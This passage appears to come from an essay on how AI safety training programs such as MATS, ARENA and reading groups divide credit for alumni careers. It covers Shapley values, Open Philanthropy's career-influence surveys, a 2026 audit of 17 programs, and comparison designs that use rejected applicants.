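| $10,000 | All three | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |

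When all the programs are necessary, the rule gives the right decision at any price. When one is enough, the best choice at any price below $50,000 is to fund exactly one, but equal shares never lead to that choice. A funder can't use the shares to tell the two situations apart, even though the leave-one-out effects differ as much as possible.

The proof fails because it assumes that each project's value per dollar stays fixed as funders spend money. Each sufficient program is worth $50,000 until somebody funds one of them, and then the others are worth nothing.

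The rule can also mislead in less extreme cases. Take the worked example above, value a career at $100,000 again, and suppose each program costs $15,000. The bootcamp's share is worth about $13,300, so a funder using Shapley values would close it. But closing it would reduce the total net gain from $25,000 to $20,000, because the reading group and fellowship do less without it. The bootcamp's leave-one-out effect is worth $20,000, which correctly shows that it is worth its cost while the others continue.

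The philosopher Toby Ord soon objected that Sempere's argument ignores what other people have already decided. If Bob has already paid into the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere, but a simple use of the Shapley value favors going elsewhere. Another commenter replied that this misapplies the Shapley value. Once Bob's money is committed, Alice is the only player with a decision left, so her share of the joint project is the full 15. Ord had suggested much the same hybrid, using Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live" and treating everyone else's decisions as background.

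The hybrid works well when funders decide one after another and know what the others have done. In the case where one program is enough, the first funder pays, and the next two see that they would add nothing. The hybrid doesn't help when all three decide at once, because no decision has been made yet and every share is $16,700 again.

### Manheim's defense and the replies

David Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, thought that most decisions are still open in practice. He began with the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of making the difference, because it must succeed while the other two fail. These chances sum to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. He argued that if a working vaccine were worth only three times the cost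 of one team's attempt, judging each team by its 12.5% chance would lead people to fund none of them.

That is a fair criticism of three funders who each assume that the other two will go ahead. But the Shapley value doesn't solve the problem in his example. Each team's share is a third of 87.5%, or about 29%, and 29% of three times the cost is less than the cost. Funders who followed it would also back nobody, even though backing one team would return one and a half times its cost.

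A commenter showed that the rule can also lead to too much spending. Suppose success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The total expected net gain is 2 if one or two teams try, but only 1 if three do. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, calculated that each of the three teams then has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs. Because this is positive, all three go ahead, although the third attempt costs 2 and adds only 1 in expected value. Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that taking part beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with their other options. This would help if one team had something better to do, but not if the alternative is simply to save the money. The first commenter proposed that the teams talk to each other and choose how many should try, which they can do without calculating anyone's share.

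Manheim answered that active cooperation isn't always easy to achieve, and that large funders keep reacting to each other. He cited GiveWell, which had looked at whether its donations to malaria programs would lead the Global Fund and an American government program to spend less. He considered this adversarial, since the other funders shared GiveWell's goal. In his view, someone who gives every year can't claim to be moving last, because everyone else will take this year's decisions into account next year. Manheim's worry is serious for a large philanthropy that pays for several stages of training, because it can't treat the other programs' budgets as settled, as a small donor to one reading group reasonably can.

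Manheim edited his post in response to a comment about what one should maximize. The Shapley values of all the players sum to what they achieve together, so anyone maximizing that sum is just trying to do the most good and never needs to work out the shares. Anyone who maximizes only their own share will sometimes choose worse outcomes, such as duplicating work for the credit. Either way, the commenter argued, the solution is to model counterfactuals better, including how other funders respond. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for this, but he thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounted to telling them to "get the correct answer".

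He has a point, because predicting what other funders will do is the hard part. The Shapley formula avoids this by treating every order as equally likely, whatever anyone knows about the actual programs. In the worked example, the reading group adds between 0.1 and 0.3 careers, depending on which other programs exist. If the fellowship is sure to continue and the bootcamp has an even chance of closing, the reading group is equally likely to add 0.2 or 0.3 careers, for an expected value of 0.25. The Shapley share of 0.183 is lower because it includes cases without the fellowship, which the funder knows won't happen. Even a rough guess about the bootcamp's future is more useful for this decision than a precise average over all six orders.

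### Who counts as a contributor

The shares also depend on how one defines the players. Sempere imagined an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. If the government is one player, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, though nobody has done anything differently. Sempere found that the charity still looked more cost-effective than the agencies, but by a factor of about 8 instead of about 46.

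Training programs have the same problem. Kairos runs SPAR and also supports reading groups. Suppose one organization runs both the reading group and the bootcamp, and all three programs are necessary. Its two programs get two thirds of the joint effect if they are listed separately, but only half if they are listed as one organization. So an organization can raise its credit by reporting its programs separately.

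Leaving people out has a larger effect. The researcher is an indispensable player too, and could reasonably ask for a share. Adding the researcher to the worked example makes four players, who divide the whole 0.9 chance of a career. The researcher gets about 0.51, and the three programs' shares fall to 0.108, 0.075 and 0.208, a total of 0.39 compared with 0.7 before. One could also add the mentor, the employer and the donors. Shapley's conditions don't determine who counts as a player, so programs that wanted comparable shares would have to agree on that first.

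### The figures that nobody has

Splitting credit among three programs requires eight numbers, one for each combination of programs, including no programs. Five programs require 32, and ten require 1,024. A computer can easily do the arithmetic, and Sempere put a calculator online, but finding the numbers to enter is much harder.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain the difficulty with two farmers who have to move a rock that is too heavy for one person. The first to arrive achieves nothing alone and the second appears to do everything, but each has a Shapley value of half. The farmers can work this out because they know that lifting the rock takes exactly two people. Donors to charities that try to change social norms don't know how many people have to change before a norm collapses. Côté and Steuwer conclude that these donors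 can't calculate Shapley values, because they would need to know what groups that never formed would have achieved.

AI safety programs are in a similar position. They can observe only the combinations that people actually attended, and can't simply compare one with another. Someone who attended only a reading group was probably less keen, or less able, than someone who went on to a fellowship, so the first person's career is a poor guide to what the second would have done without the fellowship. People who attended nothing don't appear in alumni records. The best comparison group is probably applicants whom a program narrowly rejected, but many of them go on to attend another program.

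One could also ask alumni to guess all eight figures. The averaging reduces the effect of any single mistake. If the true chance with the fellowship alone were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the fellowship's share would rise by only 0.033, and the other two would each fall by half as much. A mistake about the chance with no programs matters more, because it changes the total credit to be split. If that chance were 0.3, every share would fall by 0.033, and the bootcamp would lose a quarter of its credit. But an alumnus of five programs would need to imagine 31 different pasts, too many for anyone to consider seriously.

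No AI safety program or funder appears to have published a Shapley split of its results. Grilo commented under Manheim's post that barely any impact assessments use the method. The closest example in charitable giving is the division of credit for each pledge between Giving What We Can and the group that recruited the donor, which was based on a judgment about incentives rather than a calculation.

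Kidd mentioned the Shapley value in his response to Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, but only to say that it is hard to work out for each stage of training. He suggested judging each program by how well it does its own job, then giving the most money to the stages that most limit the supply of people to later ones. Sam Holton, of Arb, agreed that the camp and MATS are complements and that one can't cleanly compare their cost per researcher. He hoped to model a funder's choice between them mathematically.

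Kidd's approach needs less data. A fellowship's staff know how many strong applicants they turned away and whether they had places to spare, so a funder can learn roughly where the next $20,000 would help without knowing what would have happened without any programs. But the approach doesn't produce shares of credit that programs could put in their annual reports, and it relies on the programs to be honest about which of them is the bottleneck.

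## A funder's survey that divides credit among many influences

Kidd's approach depends on what programs report about themselves, but a funder can also ask the researchers. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 217 people what had shaped their careers and turned their answers into percentages of credit. Most worked on *longtermist* causes or wanted to. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and their causes include risks from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that he and his colleague Claire Zabel wanted better evidence for choosing grants.

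MATS did not exist when Open Philanthropy ran its survey, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest, but a funder could use the same method today on people who attended MATS, SPAR and ARENA. Each of those programs has asked its alumni about itself, whereas Open Philanthropy asked about many influences at once, so respondents had to divide credit among them.

### Who answered, and how much each answer counted

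The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with promising careers, preferably ones whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. One test was whether the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 took part. Each could claim $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

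That response rate of about 90% is far higher than MATS's 46%, so it is less of a problem if grateful alumni are more likely to reply. But, as Rose acknowledges, almost all the invitations went to people who had succeeded. Someone who was put off by the reading group, or who attended three programs and then went into finance, was unlikely to be invited. Some of the advisers also worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

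Open Philanthropy gave each respondent a *weight*, its best guess at how much good their career would do. Someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Advisers proposed the numbers, and the funder averaged them. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far above it. Weighting makes sense because the same help does more for the field when it goes to an outstanding researcher than to an average one. But the weights were guesses by a small group, which kept them private, and people who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher ones. The main results didn't change much when Open Philanthropy left out the 30% of respondents with the lowest weights.

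### Four ways of counting the answers

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then chose the four most important items. Next, they rated 34 listed influences, including organizations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups, and picked the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy drew four measures from these answers.

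| Measure | What respondents did | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Chose up to four influences of any kind, with no list to choose from | Share of all 867 choices |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote down anything that came to mind | Share of respondents who mentioned the influence |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 listed influences | Share of all points, after subtracting points for harm |
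| Top influences | Chose up to three, mostly from the list | Share of all choices |

To calculate impact points, Open Philanthropy counted "slightly helped" as 1, "helped" as 3, and "helped me a lot" as 10. It counted the matching answers for hindrance as −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use "helped me a lot" for at most three influences, and if they rated one influence more than once, Open Philanthropy averaged the ratings.

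Only the top factors compare programs with the other influences in a person's life. About 62% of the 867 choices were things outside the categories that Open Philanthropy tracked, such as medical school, a supportive family or an open mind. This is an advantage over a survey by a training program, because applicants who were already heading for the field can give some of the credit to their own keenness.

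But the comparison with siblings or classmates means that respondents divide credit for the whole difference between someone like Ruth and her fellow physics students, much of which has nothing to do with programs. The programs' joint effect is the difference between Ruth as she is and as she would have been without them, and nobody asked respondents about that.

### What one person's ratings are worth

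Suppose Ruth had taken the survey, found her three programs on the list, and ticked "helped me a lot" for the fellowship, "helped" for the bootcamp and "slightly helped" for the reading group. The table shows each program's share of the credit under Open Philanthropy's scale and under a scale of 4, 2 and 1, which would have been just as defensible.

| Program | Points (10, 3, 1) | Share | Points (4, 2, 1) | Share |
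|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 10 | 71% | 4 | 57% |
| Bootcamp | 3 | 21% | 2 | 29% |
| Reading group | 1 | 7% | 1 | 14% |

The reading group's credit doubles, although Ruth's answers haven't changed. Her answers don't show which scale is right, because nobody asked her how many slight helps equal one big one. Rose accepts that readers might disagree with his values.

Open Philanthropy added up the points from all respondents before calculating percentages, so people who ticked more influences assigned more credit. Ruth assigns 14 points. Someone who ticks "helped me a lot" three times and "helped" ten times assigns 60, and so has more than four times Ruth's weight in the results. That person may have had more help, or may just tick boxes more readily.

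Omar, another invented respondent, attended only the reading group and says it helped him a lot. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine his answer with Ruth's.

| How the funder combines the answers | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 45.8% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Give each person the same total credit | 53.6% | 10.7% | 35.7% |
| Add up the points, with Ruth's counting four times as much as Omar's | 21.2% | 18.2% | 60.6% |

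The same two sets of answers can give the reading group anywhere from a fifth to more than half of the credit. Open Philanthropy calculated its results with and without weights, and preferred the weighted version for estimating impact on the world. Both times it added up raw points rather than giving each person the same total.

### No influence above a tenth

All 34 influences got some points, and none got more than 10% of the total. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as important as the others, but they concluded that impact was spread more evenly.

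The scoring probably accounts for some of the evenness. If a fellowship changed someone's career and a blog post gave them one useful idea, the fellowship may have done a thousand times as much for them, but the scale allows a ratio of at most 10. On the other three measures, every mention counts the same. The survey could still show a hundredfold difference between two influences if many more people named one than the other, but it mostly couldn't show a difference that large in how much each influence helped the people who named it.

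The results also depend on who can receive credit. Among the 34 listed influences, organizations got 60% to 70% of the credit. When Open Philanthropy instead used the top factors, where people could name friends, advisers or colleagues, organizations got about 40% and individuals about 30%. Similarly, adding the researcher to a Shapley calculation cut the programs' shares.

Employers could receive credit too. OpenAI scored much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they could do. A training program would count a job on OpenAI's safety team as its own outcome, but this survey could divide the credit between the program and the employer. If Ruth's new employer had been on the list and she had given it 10 points, the fellowship's share would have dropped from 71% to 42%.

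### Splitting a workshop in half

Open Philanthropy divided credit for some influences equally between two recipients. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, ran several workshops and fellowships together. When respondents named one of these among their top factors or top influences, Open Philanthropy gave each organization half the credit, on the advice of Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders. For career advice from 80,000 Hours, it gave half to the organization and half to the adviser.

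The Shapley method gives each organization half the credit if neither could have run the workshop alone, or if each could have run an equally good one. An equal split is wrong if one of them contributed more. For example, if MIRI alone could have run a workshop worth 40% as much as the joint one, and CFAR alone could not have run one, MIRI's Shapley share would be 70% and CFAR's 30%. Rose calls the splits subjective judgments.

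He describes splitting only where people named an influence in their own words. MIRI and CFAR were also on the list of 34, and respondents rated them separately. Someone who got a great deal out of one joint workshop could therefore have given each organization 10 points, and nobody would have known that all 20 were for the same workshop.

The same thing may have happened with Open Philanthropy's own score. It ranked first or second on the measures that used the list, but Rose advised readers to mostly ignore this, because respondents may have been crediting it for funding other organizations on the list. They also knew that it was running the survey and could see their names. If Ruth had also given her fellowship's funder 10 points, the fellowship and its funder would together get 83% of her credit, the bootcamp's share would fall from 21% to 12.5%, and the reading group's from 7% to 4%.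 Counting something twice is harder to notice with points than with leave-one-out effects, because the other shares shrink while the total stays at 100%, whereas leave-one-out effects add up to an inflated total.

### Why the same people gave different answers

Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the two measures where respondents had no list in front of them. On the two measures that used the list, the groups came fourth and seventh. Open Philanthropy moved the other way, from 13th and 15th without the list to its high places with it. (All of these ranks use the weights.)

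Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% of them were inconsistent over a few hours. They first named a listed influence among their top four of any kind, then left it out of their top three listed influences in favor of one they hadn't named. A difference of a few percentage points between two programs therefore probably means little.

He was more suspicious of answers that came from the list. Someone asked "did this organization help you?" may answer a different question, such as "do I like this organization?" But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten. He had no clear explanation for why some influences did better with the list, and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. Equal weighting is a guess, though a reasonable one if the measures' errors differ.

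This uncertainty matters most for reading groups. They usually come first in a career, so respondents have fresher memories of the later, more intensive programs. Groups did well on the open question about how someone got into the field, perhaps because it invites people to start at the beginning. On the list, they had a single generic row among the names of well-known organizations. That row covered 66 groups, according to Open Philanthropy's analysis of them, so the average group gets a small share of the credit even if the row ranks well. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 44% of the points for groups, or 53% with weights.

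When the analysts calculated each group's points, they changed eight of 155 ratings to fit the rest of what the person had written. In one case they lowered a rating of "helped" by one step because the group seemed to matter little in the person's own account, which cut the group's credit by two thirds. The change may well have been right, but a group that gets someone to apply for their first program can be a small part of that person's account and still have been necessary to what followed.

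People may also misremember their past views and so give too little credit to whoever changed their mind. Open Philanthropy asked respondents at what age they would ideally have heard about effective altruism, and the answers averaged about 16, four years younger than when they did. Rose noted that people may remember having always believed what they believe now. If Ruth thinks she always cared about AI risk, she will give the reading group little credit for persuading her.

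### Shares of credit against what would be lost

Points always sum to 100%, so they avoid the most obvious fault of gross claims and leave-one-out effects. But because that total is fixed in advance, Ruth's shares would be 71%, 21% and 7% whether she owed her career to the three programs or would have had it without them.

To convert the shares into careers, a funder would have to multiply them by the joint effect, which the survey didn't estimate. Suppose the researcher in the worked Shapley example, whose three programs raised the chance of a safety career from 0.2 to 0.9, gave the same ratings as Ruth.

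| Method | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.383 | 0.700 |
| Joint effect divided by points | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

Closing the reading group would lose 0.3 careers, six times the credit it gets from the survey points. The Shapley share also understates the loss, but by much less. Another researcher might rate the reading group highly and the fellowship poorly, and the points would then overstate the loss. A rating records how much a program seemed to help, and a person can find a program very helpful even when three others would have done just as well.

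Open Philanthropy did ask about replaceability. It told respondents not to worry about this while brainstorming, because it would ask later in the survey whether "another event" would "have had a similar impact" if this one hadn't happened. So it should have information about which influences had substitutes, at least for each person's top four factors.

None of the four measures uses those replaceability answers, and Rose's posts on what had helped respondents, on groups, and on the survey's remaining findings don't report them. The public version leaves out a good deal, and Rose offered to discuss sharing more from a private version with people who needed it for their work. The answers may therefore have influenced grants, but outsiders can't tell. Even a count of how many people thought each kind of influence was replaceable would be worth publishing. The question specifies that something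 similar might have taken the influence's place, so it is less ambiguous than asking about a world "without MATS", but like the leave-one-out effect, it covers only one influence at a time.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and some of the results came out in 2026. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argues that more people should run programs, groups and events that bring others into the field. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds such work. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its largest grantees include MATS, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours.

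The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, who again named their top four influences without a list. These are some of the influences they named.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps (MLAB or REMIX) | 7 | 2% |
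| MATS, under its earlier name SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

SPAR and ARENA don't appear in the published table. The table includes only six people for MATS, too few for a comparison, and Bergal warns that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting. Coefficient Giving has since evaluated MATS without publishing the results, and no later survey of many influences seems to be public. Nobody outside the funder can therefore use its surveys to divide credit for a career among the programs that dominate training now.

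The percentages are also calculated differently from the 2020 ones. In 2020 Open Philanthropy divided the number of times people chose an influence by the total number of choices, so the shares added up to 100%. Bergal divides by the number of people, each of whom could name up to four influences. If everyone named four, there were 1,316 choices, and the 82 for university groups were about 6% of them. The same answers can therefore be reported as "a quarter of researchers" or "6% of the credit", and a university group applying for money has an incentive to use the larger figure.

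Bergal's main figure is that 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that her team was funding. Like Kairos's count of its alumni in safety jobs, it includes each person only once but is still a gross claim. She also says that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because it was running the survey.

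80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey with fewer qualifications. It reports that over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path, and uses this as evidence that AI safety would have grown much less without such projects. That may be true, but people can name a project among their top influences even if their career didn't depend on it. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the conclusion, since it was the second most common answer in the survey and gets money from the funder that ran it.

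Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, illustrates the difference in a comment under Bergal's argument. He says that one of Coefficient Giving's career grants and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his career, but that he would probably have entered the field eventually without them, only much more slowly. In a survey like the one in 2023, he could name both as top influences, and each would count as much as it would for someone who would otherwise have stayed in another profession.

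### Careers that several programs can claim

Bergal couldn't share individual survey answers, so she asked nine people she thought were doing valuable work how they got into it. She admits she picked them partly to make her case. Six of the nine credit a university group or the community around one, which fits the survey, though three of the six were at Harvard.

Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, has a career much like Ruth's. He joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, met Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, on a retreat with the group, and then did MATS with Redwood. He calls the Harvard group "probably fairly counterfactual" for him and thinks a conversation with Shlegeris on the retreat was probably counterfactual for his job. He also says the chance to intern at Redwood was necessary. If he is right about all three, their leave-one-out effects add up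 to nearly three jobs.

These influences also overlap. Without the Harvard group he probably wouldn't have been on the retreat, so the group's effect includes the effect of the conversation. If he had given the group, the conversation and the internship 10 points each on Open Philanthropy's scale, each would get a third of the credit, as if their effects were separate. According to a note in his account, the internship could have come "through MATS or otherwise". The internship may therefore have been indispensable while MATS was only one way to get it.

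Catherine Brewer followed the feeder route in Clay's data, going from the effective altruism group at Oxford to ERA, then to GovAI's fellowship, and then to a job at Open Philanthropy. She thinks the Oxford group made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, and that this led to ERA. She says GovAI's fellowship was "super helpful". GovAI would probably get more points than the Oxford group in a survey. But a six-month delay might have made her miss that summer's fellowship, and perhaps the next steps too, so the Oxford group may have contributed more than the six months she credits it with.

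Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also called the personal grants he received before MATS "super important", so the funders of those grants could claim some credit for Apollo too.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, ranked seven influences on his own career. He put a university effective altruism group first and a book about risks to humanity second. He ranked MATS's online reading group fifth and its research phase seventh, just below an unsuccessful application to another organization. If Open Philanthropy had asked him for his top four influences, his answer would have given MATS no credit. Yet without MATS he could not have had the job he has held since 2022. This is consistent with his ranking unless the ranking is supposed to show what each influence changed.

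### What Bergal concludes from the evidence

Bergal thinks the surveys and stories show that deliberate efforts often change careers. She also thinks many people whom AI safety organizations are about to hire would do more good by starting or joining groups like these. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, even allowing for bias from gratitude and a hand-picked sample, since so many people are unlikely to be wrong about all of their influences. But it mostly concerns the combined effect of earlier programs. The second claim depends on what another program would add now, when many more programs can substitute for one another, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the options.

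One commenter on her post would put less money into the earliest stages of training. They expect AI systems to improve so fast that perhaps half of those who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the systems as researchers. Someone, probably Bergal, replied that new people, including some university students, often begin useful work in less than a year. In 2020, though, Rose said that people usually take two to four years to go from hearing about effective altruism to being involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. If that still holds, a reading group that starts this autumn will, before late 2028, produce few people an adviser would recommend.

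## The 2026 audit of 17 programs and the case for shared records

Coefficient Giving's surveys, like the alumni surveys of MATS and ARENA, depend on what people think helped them. Laura Thomas-Walters looked for stronger evidence in her 2026 audit. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to search the public claims of 17 programs, then checked every figure against the live page.

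| What she looked for | Programs that publish it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind an outcome claim | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Programs that mention what would have happened without them all rely on participants' own answers. Yet according to Thomas-Walters, every program scores its applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details, so it could follow up with the people it nearly admitted.

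A single counterexample would disprove either count of zero. Kidd and someone from ML4Good both replied to the audit, and neither named one. But the 17 entries belong to only 14 organizations, because the list includes both Kairos and three programs it runs: SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project, a series of student workshops. One good study by Kairos could therefore have raised a count from zero to four.

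Thomas-Walters also noticed that the organizations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has little money, commissioned Arb's assessment. Kidd replied that the camp commissioned it because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to do the same. If he is right, the programs' funders have not required them to publish evaluations as a condition of funding.

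### How the reports treat alumni of other programs

None of the five checks concerns overlap between programs, although the audit includes MATS and the three programs most strongly linked to it in Clay's data: SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA. All three programs Ruth attended could pass all five checks and still each count her job in full.

ARENA surveys its participants on the first and last days of the bootcamp. After its fourth round, in autumn 2024, ARENA reported that four of 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety roles and 24 more were pursuing them. It cited these figures and its low cost per participant as evidence that the bootcamp was among the most cost-effective of its kind. But nobody can tell on the last day which of the 24 will need another program before they find a role, or how much that will add to the cost.

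ARENA has since reported how many people came to its eighth round from safety jobs or other fellowships, which at least makes the overlap visible. It would still need a rule for how much credit to claim when these people later get jobs.

BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role, no number of graduates and no method. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether a place at MATS counts as a role or as more training. BlueDot's earlier study of 342 alumni was more careful.

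Kairos comes closest to addressing the problem. It said that many of its roughly 80 alumni in safety jobs had attended only its own programs, so it must know roughly which of them had also attended others, and it could publish the two numbers separately. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the 80 include people who attended SPAR or the Global Challenges Project before Kairos took over those programs. If they do, Kairos could raise its count by acquiring a program, without training anyone new.

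The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Its representative wrote that the assessment includes a response rate, an adjustment for people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

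The representative's summary has no rule for alumni who attended other programs, and ML4Good's recruitment suggests it needs one. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps, and its call for applicants for spring 2026 lists MATS, the UK's AI safety institute and the European Commission among the organizations where alumni have gone on to "roles". If those roles include fellowships, ML4Good could count someone who goes on to MATS and then the institute as two successes. The cost per outcome would also be too low if it included only ML4Good's own spending, as Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp included only the camp's.

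### When a placement adds someone to the field

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have filled the role with someone equally good. Otherwise, in her view, the program has only moved a person around.

Both conditions determine how much credit there is to divide. In the worked Shapley example, three programs together raise a researcher's chance of a safety career from 0.2 to 0.9, so they cause 0.7 careers. That figure accounts only for what the researcher would have done without the programs. Suppose the employer also had a 60% chance of hiring someone equally good instead, who would leave the field if not hired. The programs then add 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 careers.

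| What the total takes into account | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher would have done | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.383 | 0.700 |
| Also whom the employer would have hired | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.153 | 0.280 |

The proportions are the same in both rows, so if every program ignored the employer, agreeing on how to split credit would still leave each one claiming two and a half times as much as it should.

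The 60% depends on which programs one imagines removing. If the bootcamp alone had never existed, the employer could still hire someone trained by another program. If no program had existed, many of those applicants wouldn't be qualified either, and the chance of finding an equal might be 20%. The joint effect would then be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 careers. A funder deciding whether to close one bootcamp should therefore assume a higher chance of replacement than a funder estimating what all the programs achieved together.

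Who else the employer could have hired matters less when alumni create the jobs. If Hobbhahn and his colleagues had not founded Apollo, its posts would not have existed. The employer's other options also matter less if the person who missed out soon finds another safety job. They matter more for junior research posts if, as Żurek's review suggests, the field's main shortage is not of new researchers.

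No program in the audit has published evidence about whom employers would otherwise have hired. The closest Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which described 15 of its headhunting placements as people the employer "weren't otherwise exploring". That shows the employers would have missed these candidates, but they might have hired others just as good. In the discussion under the audit, a commenter, evidently Thomas-Walters, suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Every program that claims the hire could use the same answer, because it concerns the post rather than the program.

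Another commenter asked whether programs should get credit for saving employers the work of finding and assessing people. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, even if a program causes no extra placements. Programs can double-count this benefit too, because an employer who already trusts MATS's selection gains little from knowing that ARENA accepted the same person earlier.

### What rejected applicants do instead

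Thomas-Walters proposes a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Near the cutoff, she argues, the ranking is close to chance, so the two groups should be similar except that one attended the program. She cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, in which one of the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed below average.

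Her main outcome would be whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A researcher could look this up on LinkedIn without a survey, so a program could study past cohorts cheaply. She adds that a program would need past applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, to use their scores, because it collected them for a different purpose.

MATS's scores are less suitable than this suggests. According to the unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 selection, about 2,200 people applied, and scoring reduced them to roughly 600. Mentors' groups, or "streams", then ranked the applicants who had chosen them, and about 120 got offers. Each stream therefore has its own cutoff, with few people on either side. The only large cutoff common to all applicants, at 600, determined only who reached the mentors. MATS reviewed earlier cohorts stream by stream, so summer 2026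 is the first with a central review, and an 18-month follow-up won't be possible until late 2027.

Accounting for what rejected applicants do next is harder. If someone MATS narrowly rejected goes to ERA, comparing them with MATS participants partly measures the effect of MATS relative to ERA, rather than relative to no training.

Economists had the same difficulty evaluating Head Start, the US government's preschool program for children from poor families. In a large experiment, researchers offered places to applicants at random. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters reanalyzed the results in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (2016) and found that about a third of Head Start's participants would otherwise have attended another preschool. On average, attending Head Start raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first year, compared with whatever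 the children would have done instead.

Kline and Walters estimated separate effects for children who would otherwise have stayed at home and children who would otherwise have gone to another preschool. They could do this because an offer of a Head Start place drew some kinds of families mostly from home care and others mostly from other preschools. The gain was about 0.37 standard deviations for the first group and close to zero for the second. They also counted the public money saved when a child left another subsidized preschool. Head Start looked marginal without those savings, but its benefits were well above its costs once they were included.

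To apply this to a fellowship, suppose as an invented example that 60% of fellows get safety jobs, that another fellowship would work equally well, and that 30% of similar people get such jobs with no fellowship. The last column gives the number of people a study would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

| Rejected applicants who attend another fellowship | Rejected applicants who get safety jobs | Gap between the groups | People needed in each group |
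|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30 points | about 40 |
| A third | 40% | 20 points | about 95 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 10 points | about 385 |
| All | 60% | 0 points | no number is enough |

These numbers are for a simple comparison of two groups, and a discontinuity design needs more people. Thomas-Walters recognizes that most cohorts are too small. The table also shows that the effect of any one fellowship becomes harder to detect as the number of fellowships grows. If a study found no clear gap, the fellowship might have been useless, or the applicants it rejected might have found something just as good.

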